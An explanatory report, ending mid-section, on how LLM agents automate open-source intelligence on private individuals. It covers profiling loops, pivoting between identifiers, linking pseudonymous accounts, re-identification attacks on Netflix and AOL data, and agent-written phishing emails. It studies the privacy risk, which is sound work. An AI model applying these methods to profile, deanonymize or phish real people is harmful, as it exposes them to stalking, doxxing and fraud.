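# Can LLM Agents Automate Open-Source Intelligence on Private Individuals?

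## What is open-source intelligence about a person, and what is an LLM agent?

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is the work of finding, linking and checking publicly accessible information to answer a question. It developed in the early and mid-twentieth century, when governments drew intelligence from foreign newspapers and radio broadcasts. It is unrelated to open-source software. When the question is about a person, the answer is often a dossier, a written profile that gathers facts about that person from many sources. Until recently, a human investigator had to do most of the gathering and nearly all of the thinking. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now run web searches on their own, and during 2026 several research groups measured how much of an investigator's work they can do.

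### What counts as open, and who does the work

The US intelligence agencies officially define OSINT as intelligence that comes exclusively from "publicly or commercially available information" and addresses specific priorities, requirements or gaps (CIA, *IC OSINT Strategy Rollout*, 2024). The sources can include any information an agency can buy. Search results alone are not yet intelligence under this definition, because nobody has used them to address a specific need.

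The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a manual for war-crimes and human-rights investigators, has the most careful definition of the boundary between open and closed information. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote it with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and issued the final version in 2022. Under its definition, information is open if any member of the public can observe, purchase or request it without special legal status or unauthorized access. A page behind a login is open if anyone may register. A paid database is open if anyone may subscribe, but closed if the seller admits only police or licensed private investigators. "Request" covers freedom-of-information requests to state bodies, which owe everyone the same answer, but not asking a company or a neighbour for a favour.

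Many professions use open-source intelligence every day. The security news site CyberScoop names police and intelligence analysts as long-standing users, and private investigators and law firms as the people one would normally hire to do this work. Journalists use it too, and the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) carries an account by the open-source team at BBC Eye, the BBC's documentary investigations unit. PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) lists stalking, harassment, impersonation and the exposure of intimate information among the abuses. One such abuse is doxxing, which means publishing someone's identifying or private details without consent, usually to harm them. The definition of open-source intelligence doesn't exclude these uses, because a hostile former partner can obtain whatever any other member of the public can.

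### The sources

| Source type | What it may hold on a private person | Who usually put it there |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines | Pointers to pages of every other type | Automated indexing |
| Social media | Posts, photographs, friends, places, dates | The person, friends, relatives |
| Professional pages | Job history, education, colleagues | The person, employers |
| Public registers | Company roles, property, court cases, depending on the country | Government bodies |
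| News and web archives | Announcements, competition results, older versions of pages | Journalists, clubs, archivists |
| Images and file metadata | Faces and backgrounds; sometimes the time, device or place of a photograph | The photographer, the camera, the software |
| Data brokers | Addresses, relatives, consumer habits | Companies that compile and sell records |
| Data from past breaches | Email addresses, usernames, phone numbers, passwords | Intruders who took it from a site |

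Metadata are data that describe other data, such as the creation date stored in a document. Social media platforms often remove them from uploaded photographs, so this source is less complete than its reputation suggests.

The information in the right-hand column can exist even for someone who has posted nothing in ten years, because it comes from other people. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes universities, employers and community groups as unwitting enablers. For example, a university announces its scholarship winners in a newsletter for ordinary reasons, sees no privacy problem in doing so, and has little wish to take the page down later. People have even less control over data brokers. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) reports that companies often resell and repurpose data after it leaves a device, which makes it hard for journalists to confirm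 whether anyone has used such data to target them.

Professionals disagree about whether breach data counts as open-source and whether to use it. OHCHR treats hacked and leaked material as "technically" open once it is in public view, but warns that law and ethics may restrict its use. An earlier article co-written by Alexa Koenig, executive director of the Human Rights Center, excludes information obtained "by illegal means", which could refer to the investigator's own conduct or to the theft behind the data. The first rule in PITG's draft ethics for journalists is "We don't hack", though the draft acknowledges that the line is less clear when the material is one click away. Intelligence services have been more willing to use such data. In *The intelligence services want more power* (2026), the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom objects that the Dutch services buy data from hackers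 and so help fund insecurity. A breach can tie an email address to accounts that its owner never linked in public, so a claim that somebody found certain facts "in public sources" is hard to interpret without knowing whether those sources included breach data.

### Reading and touching

Investigators also distinguish passive collection, which is reading what is already there, from active collection, which is interacting with the person, their accounts, or a site's account functions. For OHCHR, the clearest mark of open-source work is that investigators don't contact individual internet users or solicit information from them, so anything learned by messaging someone counts as closed. Buying a record or filing a freedom-of-information request is an impersonal exchange and still counts as open.

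This report counts entering another person's email address on a login or password-reset page as active collection. Although the searcher doesn't talk to anyone, the site processes a query about that person's account and may alert the account holder.

### The order of work

OHCHR divides an investigation into six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 74 studies, uses seven stages, from collection to dissemination. For work on a single person, both can be simplified to five steps: asking a question, collecting, pivoting, verifying and reporting.

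An investigation starts with a question, which limits the search that follows. "Does this applicant hold the degree she lists?" has an answer and a natural stopping point, unlike "find everything about her." OHCHR advises investigators to write down what they know, assume and do not know before they search, which makes them less likely to mistake an early guess for a finding later.

Collection means searching and then saving the results. An investigator whose material may reach a court saves each page's address and source code, an image of the full page, and a hash value. The hash is a short string computed from the saved file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Before saving an item, the investigator should check whether it is relevant, looks reliable and is likely to disappear, and what duties come with holding it. Someone searching out of curiosity skips these steps and so works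 much faster.

Pivoting means using an identifier found in one source to find more sources on the same person. An identifier is a detail that points to a person or account, such as a name, username, email address or phone number. For example, a nickname on a hobby forum may also appear on a photo site, where a caption gives a surname. Chen and colleagues describe such details as the anchor that lets an investigator collate documents and start the next round of searching. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) tested how ChatGPT answers surveillance requests, and one reply used the term, referring to "pivoting between datasets".

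Every pivot requires identity linkage, the decision that two accounts or records belong to the same person. These decisions can be wrong because different people share names and nicknames, and the errors accumulate along a chain. If each link is 90% likely to be right and the errors are independent, a chain of four links has only about a 66% chance of being entirely right (0.9⁴).

OHCHR divides verification into checks on the source, the file itself and the content. It also warns about circular reporting, where two pages agree only because one copied the other. When researching a person, the most damaging mistake is usually confusing them with someone who has the same name. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), a study of software that writes profiles of scholars, explains that the first few profile pages determine which scholar the dossier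 describes, so if one of those pages is wrong, every publication, grant and summary that follows will be wrong too.

The report then sets out the findings, how the investigator reached them and what remains unknown. Investigators seldom do these steps strictly in order. If they notice a gap while writing, they go back to the search engine.

### Private individuals and practical obscurity

In this report, a private individual is a person with no public role that would justify scrutiny of their life. A minister or the head of a large company holds power over others, so people have good reason to examine how they use it. A nurse or a student usually has no such power. Many people fall in between, such as a village councillor, the author of one viral post, or a witness named in a court report. Only a small part of their lives is public, and scrutiny of that part does not justify scrutiny of the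 rest.

The definitions of OSINT above do not draw this line, because they depend on whether information is accessible, not on whether anyone has a good reason to look for it. The closest limit in OHCHR's manual is the principle of data minimization, under which investigators should collect only information that is necessary for, and proportionate to, a purpose they can state. That principle binds only people who have agreed to professional standards.

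Most people have been protected by the effort it takes to gather scattered public facts about them. This protection is called practical obscurity, and courts in the United States and Europe have given it some weight. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) explain it in terms of cost in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, writing that the average person was never worth an investigation.

Suppose a parish newsletter reports that a man named Tom won second prize for his leeks at the village show. His choir's web page lists him as a tenor and gives Thursday as the rehearsal night. In a saucepan review posted under his own name, he mentions that he lives alone. Each fact seems harmless on its own, but together they suggest that Tom's house is empty on Thursday evenings, which he would not have chosen to announce.

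This is the mosaic effect, in which harmless facts reveal something sensitive once someone combines them. OHCHR uses the term mainly for anonymized datasets that allow reidentification when merged. Chen and colleagues apply it to profiling and give the result its own tier in their classification of privacy risks. The bottom tier holds facts that a source states outright, such as an email address. The next tier holds facts that a reader can infer from a single text, as when a remark about a local traffic rule reveals the writer's city. The top tier holds conclusions that rest on several unrelated sources and appear in none of them, such as the conclusion that Tom's house is empty.

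Tom has never had to think about it because of practical obscurity. A stranger would have to know that the newsletter exists, tell this Tom from all the others, and read a saucepan review. Suppose that takes four hours at $50 an hour. A stranger with no particular interest in Tom wouldn't pay $200 to learn his rehearsal night, and doing the same for a town of 20,000 adults would cost $4 million. If the price per person fell to $2, the whole town would cost $40,000. The figures are made up, but they show that practical obscurity protects people by making searches expensive. It therefore gives Tom little defence against somebody who already cares about him in particular, and it weakens for everyone at once when searches get cheaper. Paleka and colleagues point to data brokers, face-search services and skilled investigators as existing ways around it, though these generally needed specialized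 data and tools or a lot of human labour.

Researchers knew long before language models that a few facts can single a person out. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites two of the best-known results. Latanya Sweeney showed that postal code, birth date and gender together could uniquely identify 87% of the US population. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and co-authors showed that four points in place and time, each roughly a phone mast the person was near at a given hour, are enough to pick out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset.

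Some arithmetic makes the first figure less surprising. Eighty years of birth dates and two genders give about 58,400 combinations (80 × 365 × 2). If each of the 8,000 residents of a postal district were equally likely to have any of these combinations, about 87% would share theirs with nobody else in the district. With 30,000 residents, the share would drop to about 60%. Real populations are not evenly distributed, so this explains only the figure's order of magnitude.

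To put a name to a unique combination of birth date and postal code, however, someone needs a second list that has the same details alongside names. Lermen and colleagues argue that this requirement protected most pseudonymous accounts. Deanonymization, which means finding the real identity behind such an account or an anonymized text, required either structured data that an algorithm could match, as in one early attack on film ratings, or many hours of work by a skilled investigator. Ordinary forum posts lack that structure, and the people who wrote them were not worth that much of an investigator's time.

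### From chatbot to agent

An LLM is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. Without web access, it can answer a question about a person only from what training left in its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Those hold a great deal about a head of state but probably nothing about Tom, so the model may answer a question about him with something plausible but false. Chen and colleagues call the privacy risks from what a model has memorized "endogenous" and those from what it finds and links when asked "exogenous". The risks from automated OSINT are almost entirely exogenous.

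An LLM agent is a language model that chooses and runs tools, such as web search, over many steps towards a goal. A user states the goal. The model writes out what the task requires next and requests a tool, for instance a search. Ordinary software around the model runs the search and adds the results to the model's working text. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps. Palmieri and colleagues trace the pattern to a design called ReAct, short for "reason and act".

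An LLM agent can use each result to choose its next request, which is what matters for OSINT. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a study of what websites can infer from an agent's visits, describes two inputs to each choice. The private context is the user's instructions and the agent's memory of the task, and the external context is whatever the web has returned so far. If the agent finds a surname on the third page it reads, it can search for that surname next, pivoting without a person choosing the search.

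*How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) gives a sense of how much searching a routine job involves. The study ran one research agent from OpenAI and one from Anthropic 18 times each. The OpenAI agent issued 247 search queries and the Anthropic agent 203, or about 14 and 11 per run, and each run returned roughly 100 source records. The Anthropic agent could also open full web pages but never did, so it worked from the search results alone. Many chatbots now search the web too, so the difference between a chatbot and an agent is one of degree. A chatbot might search once before answering, while an agent might run a dozen or more searches that depend on one another.

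Developers can add more structure to the loop. The scholar-profiling agent mentioned above alternates between planning an objective and searching five research databases and the web, for up to 25 turns. It then assembles a dossier, and a separate critique stage looks for gaps, duplicates, contradictions and weak sources. In an article for GIJN, BBC Eye's team describes connecting several agents into a system named Haystack. Under human supervision, Haystack fetched and analysed social media material for an investigation of Russian vigilantes.

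Automation in open-source intelligence predates LLM agents. The Dutch intelligence oversight committee, CTIVD (2022), found that existing tools could search hundreds of sources at once, including phone location data and leaked social media data, and display the results visually. Some vendors had merged their data into a single searchable set that might hold billions of records. But an analyst still had to interpret the results. Palmieri and colleagues describe the scrapers and classifiers of that generation as predictable and inflexible, since each did only the task it was built for. Such a tool could return every record containing Tom's name, but an analyst had to work out that the tenor and the leek grower were the same man, and that a saucepan review was worth reading.

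Practitioners disagree about whether automation changes the nature of OSINT. In *Understanding automated OSINT tools, OSINT legal framework, OSINT governance*, Dekens (2026) complains that public bodies often let their investigators search by hand but forbid them tools that search the same public internet. Dekens works for a company that sells intelligence software and so has an interest in the answer, but the complaint is fair about access, since both methods reach the same pages. CTIVD still judged automated OSINT to be a more serious invasion of privacy. If practical obscurity depends on the effort needed to gather information, the committee has the stronger argument, because a tool can make public pages easier to combine without giving access to any new ones.

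Agents extend that saving to interpretation. In MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US* (2026), one researcher says that an agent gathers information and makes plans, "so it's not like a static search query". Lermen and colleagues note that a skilled investigator would also have recognized the clues their models used, but that the cost of looking for them has fallen.

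## Which steps of an investigation do LLM agents reproduce?

Published agents now do most of the work that an investigator can do from a desk, from planning the searches to writing the dossier. There is much less evidence that they can do two of the desk steps, telling apart people with the same name and checking facts against one another. The published trials don't include work that involves dealing with people or places.

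Most of the evidence on profiling individuals comes from three groups. Chen and colleagues give the fullest account of how a profiling agent works internally. Paleka and colleagues tested a more recent agent and withheld its implementation because of the risk of misuse, according to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article on the trial from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. Kim, Song and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether agents could collect contact details in *When LLMs Go Online*.

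In the table, "shown" means a published system did the step by itself, on real sources, with usable results. "Shown in part" means a system attempted the step, but only under narrow conditions or without measuring how well the step worked. "Not shown in public" means the published trials left the step out.

| Step | What a human investigator does | What published agents do | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
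| Fixing the starting facts | Establishes who the person is and what is certain | Keep to a name and institution that the user supplies | Shown in part |
| Planning searches | Thinks about where traces might be | Write new searches from what they have found and what is missing | Shown |
| Gathering from ordinary web pages | Searches, opens pages, follows links | Do the same, opening only pages that look promising | Shown |
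| Gathering from other sources | Uses registers, paid records, foreign-language and hidden sites | Go beyond web search in the trial by Paleka and colleagues; tests elsewhere are few | Shown in part |
| Reading text | Notes facts and reads between the lines | Extract stated facts and infer unstated ones | Shown |
| Reading images | Looks for faces, signs and places | Describe people, readable text and signs of location | Shown in part |
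| Pivoting | Uses one finding to reach the next source | Turn new facts and links into further searches | Shown |
| Telling namesakes apart | Compares age, place, job and history | Compare each passage with the starting facts | Shown in part |
| Cross-checking | Looks for independent confirmation | Revise or delete facts when evidence conflicts | Shown in part |
| Writing the report | Sets out findings and sources | Write long dossiers with photographs | Shown |
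| Interviews | Talks to people who know the person | No published test | Not shown in public |
| Site visits | Goes to the place and looks | No published test | Not shown in public |
| Requests to offices | Asks a public body for a record | No published test | Not shown in public |
| Undercover contact | Approaches someone under a false identity | Write deceptive messages, which volunteers saw only in a survey | Not shown in public |

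The starting facts get only a partial grade because, in their main trial, Chen and colleagues supplied each person's correct full name and main affiliation. Investigators often begin with less, such as a misspelt surname or a rumour that turns out to be false. The agent that Kim and colleagues tested began with only the name of a university and compiled a list of people itself, which is closer to choosing targets than to establishing a particular person's identity.

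### From single tasks to agents

Early users gave language models single tasks inside an otherwise conventional workflow. A program fetched the documents, the model sorted or summarized them, and an analyst decided what to do next. In a July 2026 survey, Palmieri and colleagues trace this first wave to a pipeline that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to extract structured information from public web pages.

The best-measured example in their survey is a test of seven chatbots on cybersecurity posts from Twitter. The test used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of a system's answers that are correct) with recall (the share of all correct answers that it finds). GPT-4 scored 0.94 at deciding whether a post was relevant, and an open-source model scored 0.90. The chatbots did much worse at picking out the names of hackers, malware and other entities, scoring about 25% below models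 trained for that job.

Even with a very good classifier, the investigator still has to read the results and decide what to look up next. An agent also makes that decision. The most complete design in the survey, from Tsinghua University, stores the people, organizations and connections it finds in a database, uses that record to direct further searches, and compares its draft with the record before finishing.

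Research on LLM agents for OSINT was still thin in mid-2026. Palmieri and colleagues classed only four of the 74 studies they reviewed as agentic. Collection was a main subject of 14 studies, analysis of 12, verification of six, reporting of five and dissemination of two. More than 20 studies raise concerns about hallucination, in which a model states invented facts, but only one measured its rate in an OSINT system's finished output. The rate was 4%, but that system used a purpose-built reference collection, its developer tested it on private data, and it failed to complete 11% of its tasks.

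The studies cover an even narrower range of sources. None of the 74 tests an LLM on non-English material at scale. Only two examine the dark web (sites that require special software to reach) in any depth, and one of those is just a proposed design. Most of the automated collection took place on the English-language surface web, which ordinary search engines index. Results from there are weak evidence of what an agent could find about someone whose neighbours, employer and local newspaper all write in Romanian.

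The survey's "none of 74" finding covers a smaller and more specialized literature than the number suggests. Palmieri and colleagues picked the papers by hand, much of the relevant work concerns hackers and malware, and 14 of the papers deal with unrelated fields such as quantum computing and surgery. One of the agents they praise also appears to be the lead author's own.

The choice of test affects how capable models appear. On a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge, GPT-4o got 91.25% right, against an average of 72.24% for 30 human experts. In another test, based on the daily work of threat analysts, models had to sort 488 articles, search 55 web addresses in depth and draft reports. None handled the more complex cases well enough for the analysts. These results are a reason not to treat a quiz score as evidence of how well a model can investigate. Both tests are older than the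 December 2026 trial by Paleka and colleagues, so they do not show the limit of current agents.

### An early test on contact details

Kim and colleagues tested something much closer to profiling, although their main targets were computer science professors at ten top-ranked universities, which deliberately publish their professors' work contact details. The agent received the name of a university, listed its professors, and then looked for each one's email address, phone number, office and personal web page.

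The researchers compared GPT-4o with no web access, with search only, and with the ability to also open pages and follow links. With search only, it did badly on offices and phone numbers because it saw only short search previews, which often mixed up the details of several professors. When it could open pages, it correctly named 570 professors and found email addresses for 95.9% of them, offices for 91.2%, personal pages for 77.7% and phone numbers for 71.4%. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of GPT-4o, the agent named 612 professors and found 94.6% of the email addresses and 62.4% of the phone numbers.

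The scoring behind these percentages was lenient. Kim and colleagues asked for each person's details five times and counted a success if any answer matched information online. Their abstract calls the 95.9% "precision", which would also count the wrong answers, but the figure is a collection rate, the share of named professors for whom at least one attempt worked.

If the five attempts were independent, an agent that was right 22% of the time would give at least one correct answer in 71.4% of cases, and one that was right 47% of the time would do so in 95.9%. Repeated attempts by the same model on the same pages probably resemble one another, so the actual rate for a single answer was likely well above these rates. The published figure doesn't show what it was, however, and a user with no answer key wouldn't know which of several conflicting phone numbers to believe.

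The same study has cleaner evidence on pivoting. The agents started from the personal pages of 50 professors and tried to list the students in each laboratory, and the researchers compared the names with those on the professors' own sites. Only the version that could open pages did this well, with precision and recall both above 90% when it used Claude.

The two models also differed in how persistently they searched. When a site had no obvious link to a list of students, GPT-4o tried ambiguous links. Claude tended to stop and report that it had found nothing, so it missed the list on 10% of the professors' sites. A human supervisor who sees only the final answer can't easily tell whether the site has no list or the model gave up looking.

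### How a profiling agent works

Chen and colleagues collected much more than contact details. Their agent, IcebergExplorer, simulates a stranger who knows a person's name and affiliation and wants to learn as much as possible about them. They present it as an audit tool for showing people how exposed they are. They tested it on 30 consenting researchers, all first authors of papers at a computer science conference, then on 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds.

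The agent works in rounds. In each round, a language model writes new searches based on the starting facts, everything the agent has found since, and a list of gaps left from the previous round. If a newsletter mentions Tom's choir, for example, the agent can then search for the choir. Reusing the starting facts in every round helps keep the agent from researching a different Tom.

Searches return too many pages to read in full, so the agent judges each result by its preview, which takes little compute, and opens only the promising ones. From each opened page, it keeps only the passages about the person, along with any images and links, and then checks more strictly that the passages concern the right individual. In later rounds, the agent can follow links from the pages that pass this check.

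Human investigators do much the same when they skim a page of search results. Both humans and agents can miss a relevant page when its preview looks irrelevant. The mixed-up previews in the study by Kim and colleagues suggest that this could happen fairly often.

The agent keeps a running record of findings that pass the checks. It can add a new fact, update one when it finds newer or more detailed evidence, and delete one that the evidence refutes. For example, if the record lists a bakery as Tom's employer, a more recent page listing a garden centre would lead to an update, while a page showing that the bakery employs a different Tom should lead to a deletion. An agent that only added findings would record both jobs for Tom.

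After revising the record, the agent reviews all of it for gaps that the next round might fill and for conclusions that follow only from several facts combined. It then uses these conclusions in the next round, so later searches can be based on guesses as well as facts.

The comparison runs give some idea of what this loop adds. Without web access, GPT-4o produced about four claims per person, and none was correct. With search it produced about eight, of which 71% were correct, and with search and extra reasoning about nine, of which 92% were correct. Inside the agent, the same model produced about 70 claims per person, far more than human analysts found in the same trial, and 92% were again correct.

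In this comparison, the loop made the profile seven or eight times longer without changing the accuracy of its facts, but it needed nearly 100 times as much text. Chen and colleagues checked the facts that the systems found, but they had no complete list of what could be found about each person. The trial therefore measures precision well but provides little evidence about recall.

A vision model transcribes readable text in the background of images, notes signs of location, and looks at who else appears, which can help confirm a relationship. Chen and colleagues scored whether the photographs the agent collected were authentic and matched to the right person. In the first trial, 77% to 83% met both criteria with three of the four models, but only 15% did with the fourth, Qwen3. In the second trial, which used GPT-4.1, 60% did.

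That score doesn't measure how well the agent infers places or relationships from pictures, so images get only a partial grade. Palmieri and colleagues cite a study in which a model inferred precise locations from photographs, but the study used only three images.

Hidden file data was a modest source of information. In its runs with GPT-4.1, the agent collected 49 PDFs and 49 images. Fifteen of the PDFs listed an author and the software used to create them, and seven of the images still contained data such as the camera model or location.

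Other developers divide the work among several agents. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2026) presents four agents that retrieve a pseudonymous user's activity, process it and write a profile. Because they start from one user's activity on a platform, this setup tests reading and reporting more than searching for scattered sources. Agents can also help connect such an account with a named person, and CyberScoop describes research tools doing in minutes what might take a dedicated investigator hours.

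Companies are interested in pivoting too. In September 2026, Lacsina reported in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that the face-recognition company Clearview was testing a tool that starts from a face match and looks for possible employers, addresses, aliases, associates and social media accounts. The tool would go further than an ordinary face search, which returns only a set of matching pictures.

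### Stated, inferred and combined facts

Chen and colleagues match each of their three tiers of facts to what is needed to find them. An ordinary keyword search finds stated facts. Inferring facts from a single text requires a language model that understands context, and finding facts that emerge only when information is combined requires an agent or a patient human.

The traffic remark mentioned earlier comes from a short post whose author also complains about the price of something in a particular size and remembers watching a television series after school. From this one post, a model can infer where the author lives and that she is probably a woman aged 45 to 50.

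In the paper's example of a combined fact, someone posts anonymously about having a first paper accepted at a conference and, in a separate post, about food near campus. The platform displays the poster's region, which has only one university. The conference's published list of papers then provides a name. The name was already public, but no source linked it to the account.

Agents can also infer habits by combining facts. The agent worked out one volunteer's weekly travel pattern, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth from posts that were individually harmless. The volunteer confirmed the conclusions and was shocked by them. Removing a phone number from a web page would not have prevented this, because the agent had not relied on any single revealing detail.

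The tiers match what people find intrusive. Sixty participants rated scenarios with inferred facts as more severe than those with stated facts, and scenarios with combined facts as more severe still. They disagreed widely about whether investigating public information invades privacy, with answers ranging from no invasion to a severe one. Many people seem to object to the finished profile but are unsure whether they object to any of the searches behind it.

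### Namesakes and conflicting evidence

When an agent combines facts from several pages, no single page contains the result, so nobody can confirm it by opening one. The result's reliability depends on whether each underlying fact was true and about the right person.

Chen and colleagues do not separately score how well agents tell namesakes apart, but they counted a fact as accurate only if it was true and explicitly tied to the target. Accuracy was 92%, so mistaken identity can account for at most about 8% of the facts. However, the people in the first trial were researchers with publications and institutional pages, which makes them unusually easy to distinguish. The paper notes that a name like John Smith takes extensive effort to disambiguate, so a trial on people with common names would be a much better test.

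*Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* tests this step more directly, using the scholar-profiling agent described earlier. It compares the agent with a person searching without AI on five scholars, and with a person using a chat assistant on another five. The task was to find pages that identify each scholar, such as an institutional homepage, which human reviewers can verify at a glance. The study measured recall against everything that the agent and the people found between them, so a page they all missed does not lower anyone's recall. The sample of ten scholars is also small, and again an easy one.

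Cross-checking also depends on favourable conditions. Several groups have independently built agents that compare a draft with the evidence collected so far and revise it. This can catch contradictions, but it may miss a false statement that was collected early and that later pages repeat. Deleting a wrong fact also does not, by itself, remove what the agent found by searching with it. The choice of model also matters. With GPT-4.1, the agent built by Chen and colleagues found about 101 facts per researcher, but only 79% were accurate.

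The agents in the survey had faced only conditions in which nobody was trying to mislead them, but false material is common enough to matter. Palmieri and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.96 million tweets from OSINT communities that put the share of misinformation at 9%. In another study they discuss, ten professional threat hunters judged machine-written fake reports to be true about as often as authentic ones.

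In the December 2026 trial, researchers also planted harmless, reversible false details online about one volunteer, 爱范儿 reports. The agent compared its sources and stated in the dossier that the person was deliberately obscuring their trail. Only one of the decoys had any effect, which was to make the agent spend 5% more of its budget on checking. A test on one volunteer can't establish how agents handle deception in general, but it does show that a few inconsistent details don't reliably confuse an agent.

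### The same steps in legitimate work

People searching for a missing relative need much the same abilities. They start from the last known facts, look for newer traces, rule out namesakes and give the police or other searchers a summary. None of the trials described here tested an agent on such a search. A successful search can also cause harm, since an adult who has disappeared may have left to escape the person who is looking.

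In January 2026, the US Department of Justice released about three million pages of PDFs concerning the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that The New York Times used to search them. The agent translated reporters' questions into database queries over the released files, the newspaper's archive and outside headlines, and its answers included citations that reporters could check. It also matched duplicate documents, which made new information easier to spot. More than 100 journalists used the agent, and it contributed to at least 20 published stories.

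The developers argue that agents are most useful to newsrooms for exploring source material, and that journalists should do the writing. BBC Eye made a similar choice with Haystack. Reuters Institute's *How BBC Eye built a multi-agent AI system* explains that a supervising agent assigns tasks, but the reporter gives instructions at every stage and the system asks for clarification when an instruction is unclear. These agents could probably run with less supervision, but their developers kept people involved because a news organization has to answer for what it publishes, a constraint that someone compiling a dossier in private doesn't have.

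Chen and colleagues used their own agent's reports to help volunteers file erasure requests with publishers and platforms. The requests led to the removal of original pages and later copies. People dealt with these organizations themselves after the agent had located the material.

### Interviews, visits, requests and undercover work

The trial by Paleka and colleagues covered only online investigation. As 爱范儿 points out, private investigators can also visit places and interview people by phone. A neighbour may know something that nobody put online, and an interviewer can ask a follow-up question when an answer sounds rehearsed. An agent can't visit a house, but its user might learn from a dossier where to go.

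OHCHR doesn't count interviews and undercover contact as open-source work, so their absence from the trials barely weakens the claim that agents can automate OSINT. Freedom-of-information requests do count, and drafting one is an ordinary writing task for a language model. No published trial has tested this, probably more because of how researchers design trials than because of what models can do. An office may take weeks to reply, whereas the agent built by Chen and colleagues finishes a profile in minutes.

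Kim and colleagues came closest to testing undercover contact. Given only an email address, their agents searched for information about its owner and wrote a personalized phishing email. Sixty participants judged the emails written for them, and 46.67% said they would click the link in the most effective version, but they saw the emails in a survey and never received them as real messages. The experiment also ended with the first email, whereas an undercover investigator has to maintain a false identity as the conversation continues.

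## Can agents link accounts held under different names to one person?

Agents can often link a pseudonymous account to its owner if the owner has written enough specific details about their life. In a test with 89,000 candidate accounts, a system built from language models found the right account for 45% of a group of professionals, and 99% of the matches it made were correct. However, everyone in that group had publicly linked their two accounts, and there is much less evidence about people who try to keep their accounts separate.

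Most of the profiling agents described so far started with a person's name. Linking accounts is harder because the searcher has either an account or its owner's name, but not both.

### What human investigators rely on

The simplest clue that two accounts belong to the same person is a reused username. *How Unique and Traceable are Usernames?* (Perito et al., 2011) measured how strong this evidence is, using about 10 million usernames from eBay and Google to estimate how likely people are to choose any given one. If people choose username u with probability P(u), it carries −log₂ P(u) bits of information, and each bit halves the number of people who might plausibly be behind it. A username should be unique among W people if it carries more than log₂ W bits, which is about 30 bits for a billion people. At least three-quarters of the usernames in every list studied were above that threshold.

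In the same model, the probability that two accounts with an identical username belong to one person is:

1 / ((W − 1) × P(u) + 1)

Among a billion people, the probability that two accounts with the same username belong to one person is about 97% for a 35-bit username and 3% for a 25-bit one. A shared username is therefore strong evidence if it is a long, odd nickname, but very weak evidence if it is a common first name and two digits.

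People who change their username between sites tend to do so predictably, for instance by adding a number. Perito and colleagues mixed 10,000 pairs of usernames that each belonged to one person with 10,000 unrelated pairs, and their method linked up to 71% of the true pairs at high precision. The true pairs came from people who had listed their other accounts on a public Google profile. The researchers acknowledged that such people may care less than others about being traced, a problem that affects nearly every later study of account linking.

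Investigators also follow links that people publish themselves, such as a forum biography that points to a professional profile. They compare contacts, since two accounts with the same unusual set of friends may have the same owner. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which a social network user's pattern of connections or list of groups was often enough to identify them. Some searchers use recovery hints, the partly hidden contact details that sites may show during a password reset.

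The remaining clues are details that recur in what someone writes. Suppose Tom, the leek grower from earlier, posts anonymously on a gardening forum. Over three years he mentions showing leeks, singing tenor and cooking for one. Thousands of people fit each description, but very few fit all three. Finding Tom this way used to require a person to read three years of his posts.

### What the Netflix Prize attack could do

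In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that an algorithm could link records of the same person by the details they shared, if those details were in a structured form. Netflix had released its customers' film ratings, with the names removed, for its Netflix Prize contest. The two researchers matched records in that data to public profiles on the film site IMDb.

Their method compares two records film by film. It tolerates small differences in the rating and the date, and it gives more weight to obscure films, because a blockbuster that appears in both records is weak evidence that they belong to the same person. In the version that Lermen and colleagues later used as a baseline, a film that c people have rated gets a weight of 1/log(1 + c), so a film with 20 ratings counts about three times as much as one with 20,000. The searcher accepts the best match only if its score is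 convincing enough.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, reran the attack on samples of 1,000 Netflix users. They took a few ratings from one user, altered some of the scores and dates, and tried to identify which of the 1,000 records the ratings came from. The old method picked the right record 98.3% of the time with eight known ratings, 90.5% with four, and 56.0% with two.

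The researchers then gave the same task to language model agents that could run code but had only general instructions to compare films, ratings and dates. With two known ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time. Claude 4.5 found it 53.3% of the time, often failing because it left several plausible candidates unresolved, and its results varied widely between samples. With four or more ratings, both agents were right more than 90% of the time. The agents' main advantage was convenience, since the old method already worked well on this kind of data but needed an expert to design it.

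Ko and colleagues also tried a case with no fixed list of candidates. In 2006, the internet company AOL released its users' search histories without their names. From about 1.6 million histories, the researchers picked 40 with recurring references to particular places, jobs or interests, excluding any in which users had searched for their own names. An agent with web access proposed identities, and the researchers corroborated ten of them from public evidence. Because the researchers chose histories rich in clues, the result doesn't indicate how many AOL users an agent could name.

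### Inferring facts from ordinary writing

Forum posts are unstructured text, so software has to work out what they reveal about their author before it can match them. This step is called attribute inference. Robin Staab and co-authors showed in 2024 that language models could infer attributes such as location, occupation and income from what people write online. In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Símon and Wilson describe the models' ability as comparable to that of human investigators.

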